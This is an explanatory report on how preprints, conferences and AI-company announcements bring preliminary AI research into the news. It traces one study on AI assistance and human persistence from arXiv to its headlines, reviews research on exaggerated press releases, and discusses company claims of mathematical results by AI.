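# Press coverage of preliminary AI research and its effect on public trust in science

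## How AI research is published and checked before it reaches the news

AI research is preliminary until experts outside the research team have checked it, for example by peer reviewing or replicating it. Reporters learn of preliminary results from papers that researchers post online, reports on company websites, and press releases that universities and companies write to attract coverage. Some of the resulting stories treat the findings as settled. Critics often say that such coverage reduces public trust in science, but few researchers have tested this claim. Most studies of science news concern medicine, particularly COVID-19, and their findings may not apply to AI.

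### Preprints and arXiv

A preprint is a complete research paper that its authors post publicly before peer review, in which other experts assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. AI researchers mostly post theirs on arXiv (pronounced "archive"), a free website that covers physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields. According to Physics Today (2026), arXiv grew out of an email list that the string theorist Joanne Cohn started in 1989 to send colleagues unpublished manuscripts, and that the physicist Paul Ginsparg automated in 1991. Cornell University housed arXiv from 2001 until July 2026, when arXiv became an independent nonprofit.

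In 2001, arXiv received about 3,000 papers a month. Monthly submissions were 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), an arXiv announcement that attributes part of the rise to AI tools. On October 1, 2026, arXiv began limiting each author to two new papers a month. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that submissions that month still reached a record 42,152.

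Before a paper appears, volunteer moderators check that it is on topic, reads like scholarship and is in the right category. They can decline plagiarized or falsified work, but they do not referee papers. The rules have tightened as machine-written papers have multiplied. Computer science review articles and position papers now need proof that a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them, The Decoder reported. Authors who leave unchecked chatbot output in a paper, such as citations to works that do not exist, risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). But an ordinary paper with a new experimental result, the kind that tends to make news, still does not need a referee's approval.

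Some papers on arXiv have already been peer reviewed. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) points out that some researchers upload a paper only after a journal or conference has accepted it, to reach more readers. A reporter therefore cannot tell from the web address alone whether a paper has been reviewed.

### Conferences, journals and company reports

Most sciences publish their reviewed work in journals. Computer science, however, relies mainly on conferences, as *Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains. Authors submit a full paper by a deadline, a program committee assigns the submissions to reviewers, and the reviewers score them, often without knowing the authors' names. The top conferences reject most submissions, and many rejected authors revise their papers and submit them to the next conference.

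Journals have no common deadline, and editors can ask for several rounds of revision. *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints* (Penfold and Polka, 2020) puts the fastest route from submission to publication in the life sciences at about four months. A paper that goes from one journal to another can take years.

AI companies also publish on their own websites. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others release technical reports on new models, "system cards" that describe a model's test results and risks, and blog posts about research. The company decides what to include and when to publish, without review by a moderator or referee. Some of this work later appears on arXiv or at a conference, but much of it never does. One doctoral student whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed suggested that industrial labs publish this way because they have invested too much in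 their research to tolerate a conference rejecting it while it loses its novelty.

### When reporters see a result and when reviewers judge it

Suppose a team uploads a paper to arXiv at 10:00 on a Tuesday, New York time, and submits it to a conference the same week. According to *Availability of submissions*, papers that arrive by 14:00 normally go public at 20:00 the same day, though moderators can delay a paper.

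| When | What happens | Who has judged the paper by then |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 10:00 | The authors upload the paper | Nobody outside the team |
| Tuesday, 20:00 | The paper goes public and any journalist can read it | A moderator, for suitability only |
| Wednesday onward | News stories can appear | Any expert a reporter happens to call |
| A few months later | The conference accepts or rejects the paper | A handful of reviewers |
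| Four months to several years later | A journal publishes it, if the authors chose that route | An editor and a handful of reviewers |
| No fixed date, often never | Another team repeats the work | The team that repeats it |

With a company report, journalists can start reading the minute it goes up, and the later rows may never come.

Traditionally, reporters usually learned of a paper when a journal published it, after any peer review was complete. In AI, they can cover a paper months before reviewers reach a decision. By then, interest in the story has usually faded, and most conferences do not announce rejections, so a rejected paper stays on arXiv with nothing to indicate that it was turned down. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints on arXiv eventually appeared in peer-reviewed venues. That overall rate is reassuring, but it is little help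 to a reporter deciding whether to cover a particular preprint.

### Why computing researchers post early

Zhou and colleagues interviewed 15 researchers in AI and human–computer interaction (the study of how people use computers). Thirteen gave visibility as a reason to post preprints. Conferences release hundreds of papers at once, and a preprint gets its authors noticed and cited before the other papers appear. One doctoral student called arXiv "kind of like an insurance" because people in a fast-moving field who need something to cite will cite whoever has already posted.

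Thirteen interviewees also said the field moves quickly, and several of them feared being scooped, meaning that another team would publish the same idea first. A preprint carries a date, which shows who was earlier. One interviewee remembered two very similar papers that reached arXiv two days apart. Others needed something to show employers while their papers were in review. Nine regarded preprinting as the norm, and one had picked it up from an advisor without discussing it.

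Complaints about peer review were nearly as common. Eleven said that reviews were poor or too strict, and seven said that they took too long. Conferences have also lifted some restrictions on sharing papers early. ACL, the main conference for research on language processing, used to forbid authors from posting or publicizing a paper in the period before submission, but has dropped the rule.

In an interview, one doctoral student named news articles and social media among the sources of hype that made it hard to work slowly. If that experience is common, coverage of early results encourages researchers to release their results early, but one interview is not enough to tell how common it is.

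The same people also saw drawbacks. Ten worried about quality control. One spoke of "a lot of overclaiming", and a professor with more than thirty years in research said there was "a lot of garbage on arXiv". Five were bothered that preprints earn little formal recognition when universities hire and promote. Some pointed out that a public preprint reveals the authors' names to reviewers who are not supposed to know them. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of two leading computer science conferences in which more than a third of reviewers admitted to searching online for the papers they were reviewing.

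Fifteen interviews can show what reasons people have, but not how common each reason is across the field. *To Preprint or Not to Preprint*, by Ni and Waltman, reports a broader, global survey. According to the summary in *Effect of perceived preprint effectiveness and research intensity on posting behaviour* (2025), the survey found strong adoption of preprints in physics, astronomy, mathematics and computer science, moderate adoption in the life and health sciences, and low adoption in the social sciences and humanities. Respondents valued free access and speed most. Their main concerns were low reliability, the sharing of results before review, and premature media coverage, and these concerns were strongest among researchers in the life and health sciences.

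Ni and Waltman's survey is weaker evidence about AI because it sampled researchers who had published in journals, and so missed computing researchers who publish only at conferences. Premature media coverage ranks among the main worries in the survey but not among the main drawbacks that emerged from the computing interviews. This may be because medical researchers are quicker to think of patients who act on a wrong headline.

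### What peer review checks, and how it came to matter

Referees consider whether a paper's methods suit its question, whether the evidence supports its conclusions, and whether the work is new and important enough for the venue. They rarely rerun the experiments and generally accept the data as reported, so a competent fraud can get past them. Baldwin (2017), in *In referees we trust?*, quotes Michael Eisen, a co-founder of the publisher PLOS, on what acceptance means: "a few (1–4) people read it over and didn't see any major problems."

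In computing, whether a paper is accepted depends heavily on its novelty, so a correct paper or a careful replication of someone else's experiment can be rejected as unoriginal. This may be why eight of the 15 researchers Zhou and colleagues interviewed thought neither preprints nor peer-reviewed papers were better by default. Three rated peer-reviewed papers higher.

Peer review is newer than modern science, though many people assume they are equally old. The Cambridge scholar William Whewell is a better candidate for its inventor than Henry Oldenburg, with whom the usual story begins in 1665. Oldenburg was the first editor of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, but Baldwin, a historian, shows that he rarely asked anyone else's opinion and printed what seemed interesting. In 1831, Whewell proposed that the Society commission written reports on the papers it received. He wanted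 to publish the reports and start discussions, but the Society soon preferred to keep them private and use them to avoid printing anything embarrassing.

For more than a century after that, refereeing remained optional. In 1936 the editor of *Physical Review* sent an anonymous referee a paper in which Albert Einstein and Nathan Rosen argued that gravitational waves do not exist. The referee criticized it. Einstein replied to the editor that he and Rosen had "not authorized you to show it to specialists before it is printed" and took the paper elsewhere. The referee was right to object, and physicists have since detected the waves. The journal had printed Einstein's previous submission, the Einstein–Podolsky–Rosen paper that underlies much later work on quantum entanglement, without consulting a referee. It made refereeing systematic only in the 1960s.

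The phrase "peer review" dates from the same decade, and at first it mostly described committees that awarded grants. It spread after 1975, when members of Congress attacked the National Science Foundation, a US funding agency, for supporting research they thought frivolous. Peer review offered something both to legislators, who wanted publicly funded science to be accountable, and to scientists, who wanted experts to keep making the decisions. *In Referees We Trust?* (Baldwin, 2026), a book-length version of this history, argues that the link between peer review and scientific legitimacy was a product of the Cold War.

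In *What drives hyped science coverage?* (2026), the journalist Elise Cutts warns against expecting too much of peer review, given its history. Cutts argues that nobody designed it to shield the public from bad science and that reporters have sensationalized plenty of reviewed papers, but concedes that a system built for one purpose may end up serving another. Review does catch errors, as it did with Einstein's, but it doesn't guarantee that a paper is right. For most of the history of science, people didn't think less of a paper because it hadn't been reviewed.

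### Replication and computer-checked proof

Replication means repeating a study to see whether it produces the same result. In AI this can be as simple as running the authors' code on their data, which exposes bugs and misreported numbers. A more demanding replication rebuilds the system from its description or tests it on new data, which shows whether the finding holds outside the original setup. Both kinds take more work than a referee's reading and give much stronger evidence. But outsiders may be unable to repeat a test if a company keeps its model and data private or retires the model.

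Mathematics allows a stricter check. Someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Once the program accepts the proof, the theorem is proved, and referees don't need to check its logic. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the announced claim and judge whether the result is new or important. AI companies have announced mathematical results with proofs of this kind, and such a result can be certain when it is announced, before any journal has reviewed it. No program can provide the same certainty that a chatbot helps students learn or that a model reads X-rays better than radiologists. Those claims depend on measurements, which researchers test by repeating them.

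### Exaggeration, hype and trust in science

A press release or news story exaggerates when it makes a stronger claim than the paper does. For example, if a paper reports that a model outscored doctors on a set of written case descriptions, the headline "AI diagnoses patients better than doctors" is an exaggeration, because the study did not test the model on patients. Often the writer exaggerates only by leaving out a caveat, a stated limit on what the study shows.

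Hype is language that inflates the importance, certainty or promise of a result, such as "breakthrough" or "revolutionary". A story can hype a result even when all its facts are correct, and it can also exaggerate in sober language.

Researchers measure exaggeration by comparing news coverage with the paper, so they miss cases where the paper itself claims too much. A reporter who accurately repeats a preprint's inflated claims does not count as exaggerating, but readers are still misled. This is a real possibility with AI preprints, because no referee has yet pressed for their claims to be toned down.

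Trust in science is the willingness to rely on scientists and their findings. Surveys usually measure it by asking people to rate scientists' competence, honesty and goodwill. It is different from trust in journalists, and bad coverage could damage either one without the other. For example, a reader who catches a newspaper overselling a study may blame the newspaper and think no less of the scientists. Trust in science is also different from attitudes to AI, since a person can consider AI researchers able and honest and still fear what they are building.

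## One study followed from preprint to headline

In April 2026, Liu, Christian and three colleagues posted a preprint on arXiv, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They found that people who had used an AI chatbot for about ten minutes solved fewer problems once it was gone, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. News sites were covering the preprint by the middle of the month. In October the researchers presented a peer-reviewed version at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), and a second round of coverage followed. Headline writers described the results as damage to people's intellect, brain performance and motivation. Reporters and a university press office added some of the exaggeration, but much of the strong language was already in the paper.

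### The three experiments

All the participants lived in the United States and came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. For experiment 1, Liu and colleagues recruited 354 people and gave each 15 fraction problems. The first few were as easy as 5/6 − 1/3, and by the ninth they were more like (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). The researchers randomly chose some participants to have an AI assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, in a sidebar beside the first 12 problems. They had given the assistant every problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After the twelfth problem the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on the same three test problems alone.

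Participants could skip any problem. Liu and colleagues told them that wrong answers carried no penalty and that their pay, $2.60 for about 13 minutes, did not depend on their score. Because guessing carried no penalty, the researchers treat a skip as a decision to stop trying. But participants also earned nothing extra for trying, so they had less reason to keep going than a student in an exam has.

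Experiment 2 repeated the fraction test with 667 people. Experiment 3 recruited 201 people to answer reading comprehension questions from practice materials for the SAT, a US college admission test. They could use the assistant for the first five questions but not for the last three. In this experiment, the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the passage in that time.

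The table below covers only the test problems, which both groups solved without help. The control group never had AI. Cohen's d is the gap between the two groups divided by the typical spread of individual scores; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. P is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if AI made no difference, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when P is below 0.05.

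| | Experiment 1 (fractions) | Experiment 2 (fractions) | Experiment 3 (reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 354 | 667 | 201 |
| People in the analysis | 307 | 585 | 168 |
| Solve rate, AI group and control group | 0.57 and 0.73 | 0.71 and 0.77 | 0.76 and 0.89 |
| Size of the gap in solve rates | d = −0.42, P < 0.001 | d = −0.19, P = 0.020 | d = −0.42, P = 0.007 |
| Skip rate, AI group and control group | 0.20 and 0.11 | 0.10 and 0.07 | 0.08 and 0.01 |
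| Size of the gap in skip rates | d = 0.25, P = 0.031 | d = 0.10, P = 0.239 | d = 0.42, P = 0.008 |

### A flaw in experiment 1, and the repair

Experiment 1 probably overstated the gap because of how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who could not do basic fractions. But the AI group had help with those 12 problems, so a participant who could not subtract fractions might copy a dozen correct answers, stay in the study and then fail the test. The same person would have been dropped from the control group.

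The exclusions removed a quarter of the control group (41 of 163 people) but only 6 of the 191 people in the AI group. So the analysis compared nearly everyone who had AI with a control group that had lost many of its weakest members.

Liu and colleagues pointed out the problem themselves and designed experiment 2 to fix it. This time everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded those who solved none, who made up 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the control group. The control group also got a sidebar with the solutions to the easy problems. It disappeared when the AI did, so that both groups lost something from their screens.

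With these repairs, the gap in solve rates shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, or a little under a fifth of a problem per person over the three test problems. The gap in skip rates was no longer significant (P = 0.239), since chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four. This experiment, the largest of the three, cannot rule out a small effect on persistence, but it does not clearly show one, even though "reduces persistence" comes first in the paper's title.

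Experiment 3 supports the claim better. It also had a pretest, and both of its gaps were significant. But it was small, and participants rarely skipped questions. The published rates work out to roughly 20 skipped questions in the whole AI group and at most a handful in the control group.

### What the gap could mean

The solve rate counts a skipped problem as unsolved, so the two measures overlap. *Persistence Study Results*, the web page of a volunteer project that reuses the fraction problems, separates them by also giving accuracy on attempted problems. Its organizer calls the project a demonstration, "not a serious replication", but the same measure can be calculated from the averages that Liu and colleagues published. The AI group was less accurate than the comparison group even on the problems it attempted, at about 71% against 82% in experiment 1, 79% against 83% in experiment 2,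 and 83% against 90% in experiment 3.

Missed practice could explain some of those mistakes. The control group worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems unaided and saw the correct solution after each error. Liu and colleagues chose fractions partly because people improve at them with practice, and people who copied the answers got less practice. The paper's word "impairs" suggests that they lost an ability they had before, rather than that they failed to warm up.

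One result counts against that explanation. In experiment 2, the researchers asked the AI group how they had used the assistant, and 61% said they had mainly asked for answers. These people solved 65% of the test problems, 10 percentage points less than on the pretest, while the control group hardly changed. They also skipped more problems than the control group (0.13 against 0.07). People who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group.

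But participants chose how to use the AI, so Liu and colleagues warn that this comparison may not show cause and effect. Their figures support the warning. The 37 people who ignored the assistant solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% for the control group, although neither group had used AI. Those 37 must have differed in some other way, perhaps in diligence, that three easy pretest problems did not detect. The people who copied answers may have differed too.

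The experiments also do not show how long the effect lasts. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, which they list as a limitation. They also did not compare shorter sessions with longer ones, so the study does not show that harm begins at ten minutes, which is roughly how long people had the assistant.

### From the paper to the headlines

*Using AI for basic tasks damages a person's intellect* (Desmarais, 2026) covered the preprint for Euronews on April 16, under a headline that continued "in just 10 minutes, study shows". The technology site Engadget ran *There's yet another study about how bad AI is for our brains*. In May, *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* (Cramer, 2026) covered the study for the business magazine Fast Company, and Carnegie Mellon University, where the first author Grace Liu is a doctoral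 student, reprinted the article on its website.

The October coverage included a press release from the University of California, Berkeley, where the co-author Brian Christian has a post. Cutts (2026) reports in *Are scientists to blame for sensationalist science news?* that the press office called the work a "landmark study" and chose the headline "Using AI for just 10 minutes erodes your ability to persist at hard things". Live Science published *10 minutes is all it takes* on October 26.

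| Coverage | Claim | Nearest claim in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Desmarais, April | AI "damages a person's intellect" | People "perform significantly worse without AI" after brief use |
| Engadget | Losing the AI led to "worsening performance and burnout" | Lower solve rates and more skipping; no measure of burnout |
| Cramer, May | Ten minutes of AI "impairs brain performance" | AI "impairs unassisted performance"; no measure of brain activity |
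| Berkeley press release, October | AI "erodes your ability to persist at hard things" | "AI assistance erodes precisely these capacities", meaning effort and persistence |
| Live Science, October | AI can "erode your motivation" in ten minutes | More skipping "suggests that AI assistance also reduced persistence and motivation" |

The claims about intellect, burnout and brain performance clearly exaggerate, because Liu and colleagues measured none of these. The Berkeley and Live Science headlines are harder to judge, because they stay close to sentences in the paper that the result of experiment 2 only weakly supports. By the usual comparison of headline with paper, they barely exaggerate.

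Engadget also misrepresented the study in less visible ways. It described the participants as people who use AI for "reasoning-intensive" work such as writing and coding. Liu and colleagues had used that phrase to describe the work chatbots promise to help with, while their participants answered fraction and reading questions. They warned that the effects will build up over years if sustained use erodes motivation. Engadget left out the condition and reported that "These effects accumulate". It mentioned near the end of the story that the study had not yet been peer reviewed.

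Cramer reported the results of experiment 1, in which the AI group's solve rate was about 20% lower and the group skipped twice as often, but did not mention the uneven exclusions. In experiment 2, the AI group's solve rate was 8% lower, with no significant difference in skipping. Cramer had evidently seen that experiment, because the story includes the 61% who asked for direct answers. The story also cites an MIT study of essay writing that did record brain activity, which may explain the "brain" in the headline.

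The Decoder put a strong headline on a careful story, *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine*, telling readers that such use "can measurably erode problem-solving skills". The article explained the flaw in experiment 1 and how the researchers had fixed it, and it reported that the difference in skipping was not significant the second time. People who read the whole article got a fair account of the evidence, but those who read only the headline got much the same message as Fast Company's readers.

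### Who answers for a press release

On October 11, the biologist Carl Bergstrom criticized the Berkeley press release on Bluesky. According to Cutts, Bergstrom compared the study to asking people to dig holes, giving one group shovels and another trowels, and taking the shovels away halfway through. The people who lost their shovels might well slow down or quit, but few people would conclude that shovels erode the ability to dig.

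Rachit Dubey, a co-author at the University of California, Los Angeles, replied that the press was "really misrepresenting our study" by implying that ten minutes of AI use erodes thinking. Dubey added that "we never advocate for that language" and that the authors were not to blame for write-ups they did not endorse. Bergstrom disagreed "vehemently", arguing that a newspaper may not let scientists check a story but a university press office does, so it is "ABSOLUTELY the author's fault" if a press release misrepresents the work. Cutts agrees that scientists have considerable control over press releases, but says they have none over what journalists do next.

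Dubey and Bergstrom were partly talking about different things, since Dubey was complaining about the press and Bergstrom about a press office. Bergstrom's rule seems fair for any author who had the chance to correct the release. Christian, who has the Berkeley post, was more likely to have had that chance than Dubey, who works at another university. The posts that Cutts quotes don't show whether any of the five authors saw the release in advance.

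The Berkeley release came months after the headlines of April and May, so it cannot explain them. The preprint's abstract included the ten-minute figure, in a sentence beginning with "Notably". Liu and colleagues used the word "erodes" in the introduction, where they also wrote that people "do not merely become worse at tasks, but they also stop trying". At least some of the strong language therefore seems to have come from the preprint itself.

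The researchers were no more cautious in interviews. In Futurism's *Dependance Day*, Dubey said of people who lose the AI, "They're also not willing to try without AI", and Engadget repeated the quotation. But in all three experiments, the AI group attempted at least 80% of the test problems after losing the assistant. In October, *The Good Thing About Hard Things* (Newport, 2026) quoted Christian as saying of the results, "You almost couldn't ask for a clearer story."

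### Strong wording before and after peer review

In a short statement for the general public, the paper says that AI assistance improves immediate performance but "comes at a heavy cognitive cost". Engadget put the phrase directly under its headline, and Liu and colleagues repeat it on their project page. The page's summary of experiment 2 gives the solve rates but not the skip rates, and its list of key findings states without qualification that AI users were significantly more likely to give up. A reporter who read only the text of that page would not have learned that the largest experiment did not confirm this.

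By October the paper had passed peer review, and the headlines were as strong as before. Zhang (2026) wrote in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* that ten minutes of AI use reduces people's ability to focus, under the headline *用10分钟AI，人类专注力就打折*. Zhang correctly described the research as peer reviewed and mentioned that WIRED and the New York Times had covered the earlier draft. But Zhang also reported that the former AI users in experiment 2 either answered wrongly or gave up, when in fact they solved 71% of the test problems.

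Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and concentration, wrote in a blog post on October 19 that the researchers "kept finding the same drop-offs in accuracy and persistence". That is right about accuracy but wrong about persistence in experiment 2. Newport also cautioned, as most headlines did not, that nobody yet knows whether the effects are permanent, and that the same people might do much better on another day if they knew from the start that they would have no AI.

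The Live Science story opened with an accurate sentence about people doing worse on "similar tasks" after losing the AI, and it mentioned that the preprint had since undergone peer review. Liu was also careful, telling the reporter by email that people "may" develop less robust abilities "if" AI routinely removes the struggle of learning. The headline, "10 minutes is all it takes for AI assistance to erode your motivation", included neither word.

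## How press releases and company announcements shape the story

News stories about health research usually repeat what is in the press release, including its exaggerations. Psychologists at Cardiff University showed how often this happens, in a series of studies that began with *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014). They found little evidence that exaggerated releases get more coverage or that releases with caveats get less. The Cardiff studies did not cover AI, where companies often announce results themselves and an executive's social media post can serve as a press release.

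### How a release becomes a news story

At a university, the usual steps are these:

1. A press officer drafts the release, normally together with the scientists. Anyone involved can still change anything.
2. The scientists approve the text. Most university releases do not go out without this approval, according to Sumner and colleagues, and it is the scientists' last chance to fix a mistake quietly.
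3. The press office sends the release to reporters and posts it online. From now on the office can correct its own copy, but not what reporters do with it.
4. A reporter writes the story. The reporter can compare the release with the paper and call outside experts, but seldom lets the scientists edit the text.
5. An editor reviews the story, and someone other than the reporter usually writes the headline.
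6. After publication, scientists and readers can ask for a correction, one outlet at a time.

Kirk Englehardt of the Georgia Institute of Technology explained at a US workshop on trust in the life sciences that press officers share responsibility for raising their university's reputation and grant income, according to the National Academies' summary, *Full Court Press* (2015). They work under pressure, releasing stories quickly to reach as many people as possible, and do not always fully understand the findings.

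Reporters who try to check a release don't always succeed. Scott Hensley of National Public Radio told the same workshop about contacting researchers to follow up on a release and finding them unavailable to discuss the work. Tim Caulfield of the University of Alberta called the whole process "the hype pipeline", but his research had found that journalists generally report what they are given accurately and that their errors are mostly omissions.

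### Three kinds of exaggeration

Sumner and colleagues gathered 462 releases about health-related research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, the peer-reviewed paper behind each release, and 668 news stories. Coders spent three to four hours on each set, looking for three ways in which a release or story went further than the paper:

- It gave stronger advice, for example by telling the public to do something that the paper had suggested only to doctors.
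- It presented a correlation as a cause. If a paper reports that people who drink wine get cancer more often, the wine may be responsible, but so may something else about wine drinkers. "Drinking wine increases cancer risk" would then be an exaggeration.
- It applied a result from animals, cells or simulations to people.

Two later studies used much the same method. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 releases from eight leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *The Lancet*, and 582 news stories. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the original study with 348 releases that the same 20 universities issued in 2014 and 2015.

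| Source of the releases | Kind of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated when the release did | Stories that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| | Correlation as cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| | Animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Journals, 2011 | Advice | 23% | 46% | 25% |
| | Correlation as cause | 21% | 80% | 26% |
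| Universities, 2014–15 | Advice | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| | Correlation as cause | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| | Animals to people | 21% | 72% | 9% |

The 2011 figures imply that roughly 70% to 85% of exaggerated stories about university research, depending on the kind of exaggeration, followed a press release that was already exaggerated, and that journalists introduced the exaggeration in the rest.

In 2014, Sumner and colleagues concluded that scientists bear most of the responsibility for exaggeration in press releases, because they approve them. Carl Bergstrom made the same argument about the Berkeley press release. But journals' releases were exaggerated less often than universities', even though authors have less say in them. This is some evidence against the view that scientists restrain press officers. Sumner and colleagues suggest that a few elite journals have less need to compete for attention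 because reporters already follow them.

The replication confirmed the pattern for claims about causes and for animal research, but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect that the measure of advice was faulty. For example, if a study links chocolate with less disease, a responsible press officer may add a warning not to eat too much of it. The coders had to count that warning as an exaggeration because it was not in the paper.

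Some of the apparent exaggeration about animals may have come from efforts to avoid identifying laboratories rather than from hype. Researchers and press officers told the Cardiff team that releases sometimes didn't mention animals for this reason. Most of the universities later promised to be open about animal research, and the rate of apparent exaggeration fell from 36% to 21%.

These studies do not count exaggeration in the papers themselves, which also seems to be common. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) found that about 40% of 168 peer-reviewed health papers with only correlational evidence already made causal claims.

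### Whether exaggeration wins coverage

The Cardiff studies offer little evidence that reporters ignore cautious press releases, though a press officer might exaggerate because they believe this. In the 2011 university sample, 57% of the releases that presented a correlation as a cause led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of those that did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

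The three studies made eight such comparisons in total. In seven, the exaggerated releases did better by 1 to 17 percentage points, but none of those differences was statistically significant. In the other, journal releases with exaggerated advice did significantly worse, at 34% against 53%.

A modest benefit is still possible. The samples were too small to rule out a gain of 20 points, and most of the differences were in that direction. Bratton and colleagues also cite a Dutch study of 129 university releases in which the exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to make the news, though that result was barely statistically significant.

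The findings on caveats are more encouraging. Only about 15% of releases included a caveat, so in 2016 Sumner and colleagues combined the university and journal samples to have enough to analyze. Releases with a caveat about a causal claim got coverage 63% of the time, compared with 47% for releases without one. For caveats about advice, the figures were 48% with a caveat and 56% without, which is not a significant difference.

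When a press release included a caveat about cause and effect, 46% of the stories did too, compared with 10% when the release had none. But caveats were rare at the time, and Sumner and colleagues warn that reporters might start ignoring them if every release had one.

### Why the correlations do not prove cause

A press officer and a reporter could read the same paper and exaggerate it in the same way without either influencing the other. The comparisons of coverage have a similar weakness, because press officers may exaggerate dull studies that would otherwise get even less coverage, and add caveats only to stories strong enough to get coverage anyway.

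Experiments avoid this problem by changing the wording of the press release and keeping the study the same. In one that Bratton and colleagues describe, trainee journalists judged how newsworthy releases were when they differed only in how strong the causal claim was and whether they included a caveat. Neither difference seemed to affect which stories the trainees picked. They said they chose mainly by the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience.

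*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger trial with real releases. Nine UK press offices sent the researchers 312 health releases just before issuing them, and the researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested matching the headline and main claim to the evidence, for example by changing "increases" to "may increase" when a study was only correlational. For the second, they suggested adding a sentence explaining whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group received both suggestions, and the fourth, a control group, received a trivial change, such as replacing "beverage" with "drink".

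The press offices were free to refuse the suggestions. The researchers then coded 2,257 news stories without knowing which group each came from. They first compared the groups as randomized, whether or not the press offices had followed the suggestions. Then they compared releases by their published wording, regardless of group.

| Outcome in the news | Suggestion made, and not made (randomized) | Release had the wording, and did not (not randomized) |
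|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 56% and 52% | 60% and 32% |
| Main claim matched the evidence | 62% and 60% | 67% and 39% |
| Story explained whether the study could show cause | 15% and 10% | 20% and under 1% |

Only the first of the randomized differences was significant. It was small and came entirely from the releases that received both suggestions. Those that received only the suggestion about headlines and claims did no better than the control group.

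Press offices had already become more careful on their own, so the trial had little chance of finding a large effect. Among releases about observational studies, 70% of headlines were suitably cautious when the press office received no suggestion, compared with 76% when it received one.

The right-hand column shows much larger differences, but the press offices chose the wording in those cases, so the results are again correlations. Adams and colleagues argue that they are more persuasive than most correlations because journalists are known to read the releases. Whether or not the researchers had suggested more careful headlines and claims, 55% of releases made the news. This is reassuring but weak evidence that careful wording doesn't reduce coverage, because the two sets of releases were so alike.

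Even if releases cause exaggerated news, better releases would solve only part of the problem. Bratton and colleagues (2020) found that the share of UK releases presenting a correlation as a cause fell from 28% in early 2014 to 13% in early 2015, just after the first Cardiff study drew attention to the problem. The drop may have been due to chance. They calculated that a fall of this size would lower the share of news stories making such claims only from about 30% to 22%, because journalists exaggerate some accurate releases and tone down some exaggerated ones.

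### The Erdős announcement of October 2025

When an AI company announces its own result, reporters often have no peer-reviewed paper to check it against. Some of the clearest examples come from mathematics, where it soon becomes obvious whether the claim was right.

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions, and Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, runs a website that lists many of them as open or solved. In October 2025, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke credited OpenAI's GPT-5 with ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then posted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems that had "all been open for decades".

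Unlike Sellke's wording, Weil's was false. Nusca (2025) reported in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". On the website, "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found such papers, which was useful, but other people had done the mathematics. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologized.

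The exaggeration took only a few words, like changing "is associated with" to "increases". A reporter could have caught it by emailing Bloom, or by asking OpenAI for the ten proofs and checking who had written them.

Even people who check carefully whether a solution is new can get it wrong. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student, posted what appeared to be the first solution to an Erdős problem that an AI had found by itself. A few hours later, another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). In early January, Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a different problem, and nobody found an earlier solution.

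OpenAI gave reporters much more material in May 2026, when one of its models disproved Erdős's well-known 1946 conjecture about distances between points on a plane. Alongside the proof, it released a paper in which nine leading mathematicians commented on whether the proof was correct and why it mattered. One of them, Tim Gowers, said he would have recommended that a top journal accept it "without any hesitation". Reporters could therefore quote named experts on the first day, although they had not chosen those experts themselves.

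### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude, after being asked to work on the hypothesis, had reached a result on a related question. Anthropic said that Claude "couldn't resolve the Riemann hypothesis itself". Scientific American put this caveat in its headline, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, and opened the article by saying that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

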